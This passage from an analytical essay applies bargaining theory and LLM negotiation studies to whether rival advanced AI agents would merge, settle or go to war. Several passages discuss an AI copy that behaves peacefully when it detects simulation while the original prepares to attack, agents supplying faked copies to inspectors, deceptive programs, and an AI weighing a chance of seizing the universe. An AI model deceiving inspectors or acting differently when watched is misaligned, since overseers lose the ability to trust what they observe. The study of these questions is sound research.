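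*Mediation and Peace*, by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), bears most directly on merging. In their model, which has strong and weak sides like those above, a mediator can sometimes prevent wars that direct talks would not, by never letting one side become certain that the other is weak. An arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement, prevents no more wars than a mediator, who can only recommend one. A merger is a way to enforce an agreement, but in this model a lack of enforcement isn't what keeps the two sides from settling.

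More information doesn't always make peace more likely, either. On Slantchev's reading, Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it chose to fight once it knew. A deal with an opponent like that fails because nobody believes he will stop at what the deal gives him, not because of private information.

### A limit that holds under any bargaining rules

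Private information can destroy value without any threat of war. Two agents may fail to agree on a trade even when each holds something the other could use better. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest such case, in which a seller has one indivisible object and a buyer may want it more. Each knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as random. They asked whether any bargaining rules could ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The rules had to work without money from outsiders and leave each side free to stay out if it expected to lose, given its own value.

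They proved that no such rules exist if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range has some chance of occurring.

A proof can cover every possible set of bargaining rules because every bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report their values truthfully. Economists call this the revelation principle. Suppose two sides are playing a bargaining game, with whatever offers, threats and delays it allows, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. Each side could instead tell its value privately to a referee, who plays both strategies on their behalf and announces the result. If either side could gain by lying to the referee, it could also have gained in the original game by playing as though its value were different, and by assumption it couldn't. Anything that holds for all schemes of honest reporting therefore also holds for all bargaining.

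Honest reporting is expensive. The referee can get it by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, because neither can then improve its own price by lying. But if the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7. Somebody has to supply the missing 0.4, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible when both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from efficient trade, and two AI agents with no authority above them have nobody to pay it.

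Without a subsidy, the best possible rules in this case produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64 instead of 1/6, a loss of about 16 percent. Under these rules, 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the trades with the smallest gains.

A simple game already achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48. They don't trade, and they lose the 0.2 they could have shared, because each tried to get a slightly better price.

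The condition about overlapping ranges explains why hidden war costs did so little damage under a fixed rule. If every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does, any price in between works for everyone. When both sides in a dispute know the odds of victory, dividing the stakes according to those odds works in the same way. When strength is hidden, no division is sure to be acceptable to both sides, because one strong side may insist on more than another strong side is willing to give.

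The theorem also fails if only a few separate values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But the theorem holds again if there is even a small chance of the values in between, so this exception probably doesn't help much in practice.

When agents can choose how much to trade, private information tends to make them trade too little. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, show that for a class of preferences with uniformly distributed private information, even the most efficient rules leave the outcome biased towards the status quo. AI agents dividing up resources might therefore lose value by trading too little, without any visible breakdown in bargaining.

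### Why a merger meets the same limit

Founders have to bargain over the weights in a merger, and each can still refuse to merge. A founder that would do well alone can insist on a larger weight, so every founder has a motive to exaggerate how well it would do alone. In the example with hidden war costs, A might propose a merged agent that devotes 0.7 of the stake to A's goals and the rest to B's. If B's cost of war is below 0.1, B prefers to fight, just as it would if offered a treaty with the same division, so the risk of war is still one in three.

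The revelation principle also applies here, so a referee could replace any procedure the founders use to set the weights, but would have the same difficulty getting honest reports. If the founders are negotiating over a single asset and their values for it are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they can realise expected gains of at most 9/64, out of a possible 1/6. Company mergers face the same problem. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, lists them among the negotiations in which payments are central, then restates the theorem as a basic obstacle to efficient agreements.

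The founders could agree to let the merged agent set the weights once it has access to both their records and can see who exaggerated. This would work if the records are genuine and complete. The theorem implicitly assumes that neither player can prove its value to the other, as lecture notes from Ohio State University point out. That assumption fails if AI agents can open themselves to inspection. But they could then also do so before signing an ordinary contract, so inspection gives merging no particular advantage.

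#### Agreeing before the secrets exist

The impossibility depends on when the parties agree. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found rules that produce efficient trade without a subsidy. Under those rules, a party that already knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. But before the parties learn their values, each can expect to gain, so both would agree to the rules.

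For uniform values, one can work out such rules explicitly. Let $v_S$ be the seller's reported value and $v_B$ the buyer's. The object goes to whichever side reports the higher value, and in every case, whether or not it changes hands, the buyer pays the seller

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{v_B^2-v_S^2}{2}.$$

(A negative number means the seller pays.) A seller that overstates its value is more likely to keep the object but receives a smaller payment, and the two effects balance exactly when it tells the truth. The same is true of the buyer. Before they know their values, each side expects to gain 1/12, and together they collect the full 1/6. Once they learn their values, some regret having agreed. A seller that values the object at 0.9 expects to lose about 0.08, mostly because there is a 10 percent chance that it must give up the object for only about 0.30. Any seller with a value above about 0.59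 would refuse these terms if it knew its value before agreeing.

If the parties wait until they know their values, the best rules give each of them 9/128 on average, or about 0.070, compared with 0.083 under an early agreement. Separate agents can get the gain from agreeing early, because the payment formula is an ordinary contract. Founders who arrange a merger before they know their values do equally well, since the merged agent uses the object wherever it is worth more.

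Early agreement would also help avoid war. In the top row of the table, A's gamble leaves A with about 0.633 on average and B with about 0.317. Before B knows its own cost, both would do better to agree on a peaceful division of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. But if B then learns that its cost is below 0.05, it would rather fight than keep the bargain, so the early agreement works only if it is binding.

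Two AI agents that have grown powerful separately will presumably know a good deal about their own strength by the time they meet, so it will be too late to make an agreement about strength before they have that knowledge. They could still agree in advance on everything they haven't learned yet, such as what their future discoveries will be worth or which resources they will need. Private information would then reduce what they gain from the first negotiation but, at least in theory, not what they gain afterward.

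In the long run, a merger may have a modest practical advantage. The payment formula for the early contract assumes that both sides know how likely each possible value is and that neither minds risk. If they have the probabilities wrong, the payments will no longer make honesty worthwhile. A merged agent needs no such payments because it has no other party to keep honest. The size of this advantage depends on how often new private information would arise between the separate agents and how badly they would design incentives for each other. No one appears to have estimated either.

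The starting position matters too. The Ohio State University notes work through a case where the two sides already know their values, but each owns half of the object. Both report a value, and whichever reports more buys the other half for a third of the reported value. Honest reporting is the best strategy for both, the object always ends up where it is worth most, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. This works because neither side knows whether it will be the seller, who wants to exaggerate its value, or the buyer, who wants to understate it. So agents that hold roughly equal shares of what they are trading may escape the limit by adding a buy-out clause to their treaty, but agents that start with very unequal shares have less chance of doing so.

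### What people and language models lose

The best evidence on how much private information costs people comes from used cars. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) studies about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from rental companies, banks and manufacturers. Each car first goes through an auction. If the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers. About 35 percent of these negotiations end without a sale.

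Some of these negotiations should fail, because the seller values the car more than the buyer does. To find out how many, Larsen estimated the buyers' values from their bids and put upper and lower bounds on the sellers' values from how they responded to the auction price. In more than half of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Buyers and sellers lost between 17 and 23 percent of the possible gains on cars sold by dealers, and between 12 and 20 percent on cars from large institutions.

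Private information alone explains only a small part of those losses, even though the figures are close to the 16 percent in the uniform example. Larsen calculated that the best possible bargaining rules, given the same private information, would lose only about 9 to 59 dollars a car. The actual bargaining fell short of those rules by a further 377 to 1,123 dollars on dealers' cars and 223 to 834 dollars on institutions' cars. Larsen suggests that the system of alternating offers may be inefficient, that traders may have fallen into bad habits within it, or that the ideal rules may be too complicated or require too much shared knowledge to use in practice. This is fairly encouraging for AI agents. If they can find and follow better rules than car dealers do, they could recover most of such a loss without merging.

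Hard bargaining also wastes value in the laboratory. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, ran a market in which players could bargain without showing each other their bids. It was twice as efficient as a market without bargaining, but some players held out for too large a share of a surplus whose size they didn't know, which reduced total gains.

Liang and Xu (2026) ran similar tests on language models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with each other over a supply contract in 9,840 simulated negotiations. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment.

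In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, where each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 percent ended in a deal. Before any allowance for delay, the models captured 95.4 percent of the first best. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 came from deals on poor terms, such as the wrong quantity, 1.1 from failed talks, and 0.6 from deals in which one side accepted a loss. Almost all the loss-making deals involved the weakest tier of models. The strongest tier always reached a deal and captured 98.9 percent of the first best.

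Delay did more damage. The models took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark with fully rational players. Liang and Xu estimate that the extra rounds lost between 21 and 34 percent of the first best, while the benchmark keeps 96.4 percent even after delay. But these losses depend on the prompts, which set the loss from each round at between 10 and 60 percent of the deal's value to one side or the other, though a real round takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. If agents were negotiating while already at war, delay might really be that harmful. In peacetime, delay would hardly matter for systems that can exchange thousands of offers in an hour.

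The models seem to have hidden information from each other, as theory predicts. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand buyers more often than the reverse, and bought about 7 percent less than the efficient quantity. But they didn't do this most when it would have been most profitable, which suggests a rough habit more than a calculated strategy.

In this experiment only one side had a secret, and a profitable deal always existed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the theorem's conditions. The buyer and the seller each had a secret limit price, and in a third of the cases no price suited both. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, played 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. When a profitable deal existed, they reached one between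 86 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and its role.

Bergemann and colleagues don't report how much of the total surplus this represents. It could well be most of the surplus, since the failed deals may be the ones with little to gain. A rough check is possible for the Craigslist items. Somebody who knew how the researchers chose the limit prices could have posted a fixed price equal to the highest limit a seller might have. About 89 percent of the worthwhile deals would have gone through, but they would have contained about 98 percent of the possible gains. So private information imposed only mild limits in this test, and the high deal rates don't show that the models had overcome them.

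As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit price, well above any other model, and then conceded quickly. It got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Tough opening demands therefore don't have to cause breakdowns, at least against opponents that keep talking. They did cause some bad deals, though. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of cases.

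Some losses have little to do with private information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that language models selling to several buyers at once tend to fix on an early high bid and never discover who would have paid more. Training on the profits from deals improved their search. As with the car dealers, better bargaining recovered losses that might have been attributed to private information in a comparison with the first best.

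### From prices to wars

None of these studies measures how often AI agents would fight. When a sale fails, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money, but when a settlement fails, one side may attack and the other can't simply walk away. The studies also concern hidden values, but it is hidden strength that can make war unavoidable under any rules. Traders make thousands of deals and can live with the average result, while an agent that might not survive a single failure will care about more than the average. The language models were following written instructions about what to value, so they may bargain differently from an agent that wants the stake for itself.

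It isn't clear whether losses from failed price negotiations overstate or understate the losses to expect from war. A failed war negotiation destroys far more than a failed sale, but the larger loss also gives both sides a reason to be careful. In the top row of the table, raising the loss A itself would suffer in a war from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the risk of war, from 1/3 to 1/6. Each war then destroys 0.225 instead of 0.15, but the expected destruction falls from 0.05 to just under 0.04. An attacker that expects to suffer very little doesn't have this reason to be careful.

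## How well advanced agents could know each other

Private information does no damage once the other side learns it, and two advanced AI agents might learn much more about each other than rival states or car dealers can. One agent could study the other's behavior, read its code, or run copies of it to see what they would do. An agent could also reveal facts about itself in a form the other can check, which economists call verifiable disclosure.

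Even imperfect knowledge of a rival's strength can prevent most wars. In the earlier example of hidden strength, half of all agents are strong, a strong agent beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and a war costs each side 0.1. When nobody can check anyone's strength, at least a quarter of encounters end in war. Now suppose each agent can test the other, both see the results, and each test is right 90 percent of the time. If the results match, the agents split the stake evenly. If they differ, the agent that tested strong takes 0.67 of the stake. The only agents that would rather fight are strong ones that tested weak. Just under 10 percent of encounters involve at least one of them, so the expected destruction falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. If the tests are right 99 percent of the time and the uneven split is 0.7 to 0.3, about 1 percent of encounters end in war.

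This assumes that agents can't cheat on the tests. Every weak agent would like to appear strong, and a test that all of them can pass is useless. The important question is therefore how well an agent can judge a rival that is trying to fool it.

### Watching a rival and reading its code

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to get and probably the easiest to fake. A weak agent can act like a strong one unless it would lose more by doing so than it could gain, as it might by fighting several battles. Peacetime behaviour may also reveal little about how an agent would fight.

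Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives seven reasons why an AI's chance of winning a war against humans would be hard to estimate. Five of them would also make it hard for an AI to estimate its chances against another AI. A score on a standard test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, with weapons that have never been used before, and they would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. Even the makers of trained AI systems can't easily interpret how they work, and the systems often do surprising things in situations unlike those they were tested in. The other two reasons, that AIs run on silicon and decide much faster than humans, would matter less between two AIs.

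Two agents that don't know who would win a war can still avoid one if they are equally uncertain, as Goldstein acknowledges. If both think the odds are even, they can split the stake evenly. Bargaining can fail when their estimates differ. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B thinks A would win with probability 0.4, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. A then won't accept less than 0.6 of the stake, and B won't give up more than 0.5, so they can't agree on a split. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree in this way because they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and because bluffing works better when nobody knows what AIs can do. Two AIs with similar training might agree more easily, since each could repeat the other's analysis.

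Copies of an agent would be much better evidence of how it would act than its past behaviour, because a rival could test them in thousands of simulated wars. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs could let their counterparts inspect copies of them for long enough to understand what the AGIs have committed to.

There is some early evidence on whether AI systems can read each other's strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves, and can read each other's programs. They tested how well leading language models predict and classify such programs, and also had models write programs for two-player games and for populations in which successful programs spread. The models wrote cooperative programs, programs that simply maximised their own payoff, and deceptive programs,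 so open code doesn't stop an agent from trying to mislead its readers. A program written for a game is also far easier to read than a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

### How silence gives a weak agent away

If agents can prove how strong they are, even those that would rather not may end up proving it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) credits this argument, known as unravelling, to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and only B knows which. B can prove the figure but can't fake a proof, and A always gives B a share equal to A's best estimate of that chance.

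1. If B never disclosed anything, A would estimate 0.5, the average. A B whose chance is 0.8 therefore does better by proving it.
2. A now knows that a silent B has a chance of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The average of these is 0.4, so a B whose chance is 0.6 proves it too.
3. Silence now leaves only 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3, so a B whose chance is 0.4 also prefers to prove it.
4. Only the weakest B has no reason to speak, and A gives any silent B 0.2.

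A learns B's strength in every case. If this always worked, agents that could prove their strength would need no other solution to the problem of private information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) note in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that disclosure can fail, for example because it may be costly or because A may be unsure whether B can disclose at all. Suppose there is an even chance that B cannot prove anything. A silent B might then be a strong one that lacks proof, so A's estimate of a silent B's chance of winning settles at about 0.43. A B whose chance is 0.4 now prefers to stay silent even if it has proof. Strong B's without proof suffer most. If a war costs B 0.1, a B whose chance is 0.8 would rather fight for an expected 0.7 than accept 0.43.

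Unravelling can also stop when the other side has only a few possible responses. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer will take the product with an add-on if she expects the quality to be at least 3/4, and the seller earns nothing from any other sale. Whenever the quality is above 1/2, the seller can prove only that. The buyer then expects a quality of 3/4 and takes both, so the seller succeeds half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it always proved the exact quality. If A's only choice were whether to attack, a B of middling strength could hide among strong ones in the same way.

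Being able to disclose can even hurt an agent. Take the earlier case where A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and B's cost of war is between 0 and 0.30. If B proves its cost, A will leave it only what it could get by fighting, so no B gains from disclosing, and those with high costs would lose. But suppose A commits to giving a bonus of 0.01 to any B that proves its cost. The Bs with the lowest costs would disclose to get the bonus. A would then infer that the silent Bs had higher costs and demand more from them, which would lead more of them to disclose, until every B did. This would prevent war, but B's average payoff would fall from about 0.317 to 0.26, while A's would rise from about 0.633 to 0.74. If B could choose its own design before learning its cost, it would therefore choose one that nobody can inspect.

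*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases more generally, where one party learns the other's secret and uses it to hold the other to the worst terms it will accept. In some equilibria, the party whose secret it is ends up worse off than if it had no way to prove anything.

### Disclosing on condition

Some facts are dangerous to reveal because a rival could use them in an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which A offers B a share of some territory and B either accepts or fights. Only B knows whether its army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack unless it knows where the weak point is. Inspectors assessing B's army would also find the weak point.

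For example, suppose a strong B would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and a war costs each side 0.1. If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong, A does best to offer 0.2. A weak B accepts. A strong B fights, because it expects 0.5 from war. If a strong B let the inspectors in, A would raise its offer to 0.5 but would also attack the weak point, leaving B with less than 0.5. So a strong B keeps the inspectors out, and the risk of war stays at 30 percent.

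As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B open itself to inspection only if A has committed to offering fair terms and not exploiting B's weak point. For example, A could commit to giving a strong B 0.52 and a weak B 0.22. Either kind of B then gets 0.02 more than before, and A expects 0.69 instead of 0.65. A strong B still has to prove its strength, because otherwise a weak B would claim to be strong and get 0.52.

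DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) turn this idea into a general model in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Each agent has a type, which is everything it privately knows. After learning its type, each agent chooses a device. A device is a rule that fixes what the agent will do and to whom it will disclose its type, depending on which devices the others have chosen.

They prove that any outcome the agents could jointly bring about, including an efficient one, is an equilibrium of the game if it gives every type of every agent at least as much as that type could secure when all the others tried to hold it down. In their proof, all the agents have matching devices. If everyone uses the agreed device, each agent discloses its type and carries out the agreed plan. If one agent uses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it, and by assumption it can't do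 better under punishment than under the plan. The others have to keep their types secret because the punishment may work only if the agent doesn't know what it is facing.

Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents that can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types. In that theorem, an outcome is possible only if no agent would gain by lying about its type. The same requirement makes efficient trade impossible in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but it disappears once agents can prove their types. A buyer and a seller whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 could disclose their values, trade at a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher, and collect the full average gain of 1/6 instead of 9/64. Unlike the early contracts described above, this works even if both already know their own values.

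Conditional disclosure can help even when nobody has a weak point to hide. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, as both sides in an arms race pay for their weapons. Each firm's value for the prize could be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with value $s$ bids $s^2/2$. On average, the two bids add up to half of what the prize is worth to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firms can let the one with the higher value win for almost nothing, which roughly doubles each firm's expected gain.

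The theorem assumes that the agents start from the same probabilities about each other's types, can prove their exact types, and have access to a random signal they all trust. It also assumes that each agent can read the others' devices and be sure that these devices control what the others do. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor current AI systems come close to meeting these conditions, and they call their framework an idealised standard.

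One requirement, that the agents use exactly matching devices, can be relaxed by replacing the devices with computer programs that check how the other programs would act. To avoid checking each other forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but if the chance is 1 percent, it can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

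The theorem also doesn't determine which efficient outcome the agents will reach. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the territorial deal, B gets a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.6 or 0.3 with the numbers above. A would then expect 0.61, less than the 0.65 it expects from gambling on war, and would agree only because B has committed to fight if A refuses. If both agents can make such commitments, their commitments may conflict.

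### Inspections that reveal too much

States have long faced the weak-point problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an arms race leaves both sides poorer. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Since a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, Coe and Vaynman look for a reason why it might refuse.

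In their model, A rewards B for not arming and takes the reward away if it catches B trying. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability $\lambda$ and costs B $k$, and A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability $\tau$. If $S$ is the most that A can offer B for complying and $G$ is what B would gain by arming successfully, then B can be trusted when

$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G-k.$$

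This leaves out the discount that both sides apply to future payoffs. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, $k$ is 0.05 and $S$ is 1. A then has to detect at least 28 percent of unsuccessful attempts if $G$ is 4, and at least 72 percent if $G$ is 8.

Inspectors checking whether B is arming also learn where B's bases are and how good its other forces are, which improves A's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of monitoring, A would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. If catching cheating takes more monitoring than that, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

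Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies presumed the programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded in 2003. The logic of unravelling correctly implied that Iraq had something to hide, but Iraq was protecting the security of its regime rather than active weapons programmes.

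Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, whose limits would have required inspections. Most Cold War arms agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

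They expect the problem to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and hard to tell apart from civilian goods, and for weapons kept close to other secrets. AI agents seem to fit this description well. Software takes up almost no physical space and can be copied in moments, and a computer running an attack looks much like a computer doing anything else. The code that determines how well an agent fights may also contain its plans and flaws.

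On the other hand, a software inspector can be erased before it leaks private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two agents placing copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report only what each agent's device is set to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator, but they must trust the box. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from secret inputs, might serve the same purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes research on monitoring that preserves privacy.

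Zero-knowledge proofs could also help. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. B could publish a digital fingerprint of its code and prove that the code with that fingerprint passes an agreed test. But the proof would cover only the fingerprinted code, so it couldn't rule out other code or a hidden factory.

Where these methods work, two agents have less reason to merge, because they could jointly build an inspector that calculates a fair settlement without controlling any of their resources.

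### Can one advanced agent really model another?

One reason to hope that AI agents will understand each other very well is that they are expected to be much more intelligent than people. But the agents they are trying to understand will be more intelligent too. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why even very capable AIs might go to war. One is that a very complex agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

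However, A doesn't have to predict everything B will do. A novice can predict the result of a chess champion's game quite well without being able to predict the champion's moves. Similarly, A needs only approximate values for a few figures, such as B's chance of winning and B's cost of war. In one earlier example, A had no reason to risk war even though B's highest possible cost was more than three times its lowest.

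An agent could also make itself harder to predict by choosing at random. This protects it in a battle but does little to prevent a settlement. If A knows that B will attack from the north with probability 0.7 and from the south with probability 0.3, A can work out the odds of victory as well as B can, because B doesn't yet know where it will attack either. Encryption is a bigger obstacle. B could encrypt its records with a key that no inspector has, leaving A to guess what they contain.

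Even if B hands over a copy of itself, A has to know that the copy is genuine. B could supply a weaker or friendlier version, or keep a modified copy running elsewhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that it is difficult to show that the code an agent has shared is the code that governs its behaviour, but the theory of games between readable programs mostly assumes that it is. If the agents could find a trusted third party, it could run them both on its own machines and vouch for them. Without one, cleverer agents may get better at both spotting fakes and making them, and it is hard to say which ability would improve faster.

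A genuine copy can also mislead, because if it can tell that it is in a simulation, it might behave peacefully there while the original prepares to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore never let their programs learn how deep they are in a chain of simulations. A program that knew could cooperate when simulated and betray the other side for real. It would be much harder to keep an advanced agent from working out whether it was in a simulation.

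Some agents will prefer not to be understood. In the example with the bonus, B would lose about 0.057 on average by becoming transparent. A could compensate B with a binding promise of 0.35, as in the early agreement described above. But if B already knows that its cost of war is very low, it will want more.

AI agents might also understand each other less well than people do. People can often guess what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, but two AIs with different designs and training may not be able to. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects to their remedy, arguing that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

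Advanced agents could also know each other well. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the enormous cost of training a system over millions of copies. If two agents are copies of one system with different instructions, each could learn a lot about the other by examining itself. Two unrelated agents could still build successors whose designs both can easily understand.

The other two reasons Clifton and colleagues give why capable AIs might go to war concern the early period of AGI development. Building a more transparent successor may take time, and an agent that spends time on this could fall behind a rival that spends it gaining power. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings. Partial progress could make things worse. For example, if agents become better at making threats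 credible, they may make more threats, and some of those will end in conflict.

Merging wouldn't help agents get through this early period, because they would need the same facts to agree on weights as to agree on a treaty. The founders would also have to make sure that neither was keeping resources or a spare copy of itself out of the merger.

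## Stakes that cannot be divided

If a stake cannot be divided, two agents could know everything about each other and still find no settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon accepted that this could explain a war in principle, but he thought the real question was what stops the two sides from creating a compromise.

### Indivisible or just valuable

*Fair division with divisible and indivisible items* (2016) defines an item as divisible if one can split it at any point along a continuum without destroying its value. Whether splitting a stake destroys its value depends on both the stake and what the agents want from it.

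Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI whose utility rises in proportion to the resources it controls. If this AI had a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return for staying peaceful. That demand is enormous, but dividing the universe can meet it. Half the universe would be worth nothing, however, to an AI that gets no utility unless it controls at least 60 percent.

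Raising the value of a stake narrows the bargaining range but does not by itself eliminate it. If the stake in the running example became ten times as valuable to both A and B while the costs of war stayed the same, each side's cost would fall from 0.1 of the stake to 0.01, and the range of shares for A would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. They could still agree on 0.6 if they could divide the stake at any point. If they could divide it only into thirds, no division would fall within the new range, although giving A two-thirds would have worked before. A stake that comes in large pieces is therefore more likely to cause a war when both sides value it highly.

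### Payments, turns and packages

The simplest remedy is a side payment. A could take the whole stake and give B something else worth between 0.3 and 0.5, which would leave both better off than war. Since the payment can be any size, it makes the stake divisible in effect. Fearon points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) models one side either offering its rival money to stay out of a costly contest or asking for money to stay out itself.

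When agents contest several things, they can use prices to decide who gets what. In one procedure from *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022), two agents each name a price for the whole collection, and the one with the lower price becomes the seller. The seller divides that price among the items, and the buyer buys whichever items it wants at those prices. Suppose A and B contest the two sites from the earlier example but can't split either one. A values X at 8 and Y at 2, and B values X at 3 and Y at 7. If B becomes the seller at a total price of 5, it might charge 1.5 for X and 3.5 for Y. A then buys only X and ends up with 6.5, while B ends up with 8.5. Each site goes to the agent that values it more, as it did under the swap. But the procedure treats both agents as having equal claims, so an agent that expected to win a war would want to change it.

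Selling the stake to an outsider and sharing the money works less well than a direct payment between the agents. Bredereck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, study such sales for two agents who would otherwise have to split an item. In one of their examples, the first agent values two items at 70 and 30, and the second values them at 60 and 40. Either item would sell for 20, and they can sell only one. However they divide the items and any money from a sale, one agent would prefer the other's share. But if the first agent could take the more valuable item and pay the second between 10 and 20 directly, neither would prefer the other's share. Two AIs that controlled everything between them would also have no outside buyer.

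The two sides could also take turns. The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate every few years, and that doing so would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. AI agents might not care about such conventions. They could easily take turns using a telescope, but taking turns with something that makes its holder stronger is riskier, because the first holder may refuse to hand it over.

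Finally, the agents can link several disputes, so that A wins one and B wins another. Fearon considers most international disputes complicated enough to allow this. In practice, states often find it hard to link issues or pay each other, which he attributes more to domestic politics than to the issues themselves. For example, the rise of nationalism made it harder for leaders to trade territory as earlier rulers had done.

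### A lottery at the odds of war

If all these remedies fail, A and B can still draw lots. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that there is always a lottery both sides prefer to war. War over an indivisible stake is already a lottery, but fighting destroys some of the stake's value. If A wins with probability $p$ and fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of the value, war is worth $p(1-d)$ to A and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to B. A lottery with the same odds but no fighting is worth $p$ to A and $1-p$ to B. If $p$ is 0.6 and $d$ is 0.2, replacing war with this lottery raises A's expected value from 0.48 to 0.6 and B's from 0.32 to 0.4.

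The odds of the draw don't have to match those of war exactly. In the running example, where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, both prefer a draw to war if it gives A between a 50 and a 70 percent chance of winning. The bargaining range still exists, as a range of probabilities.

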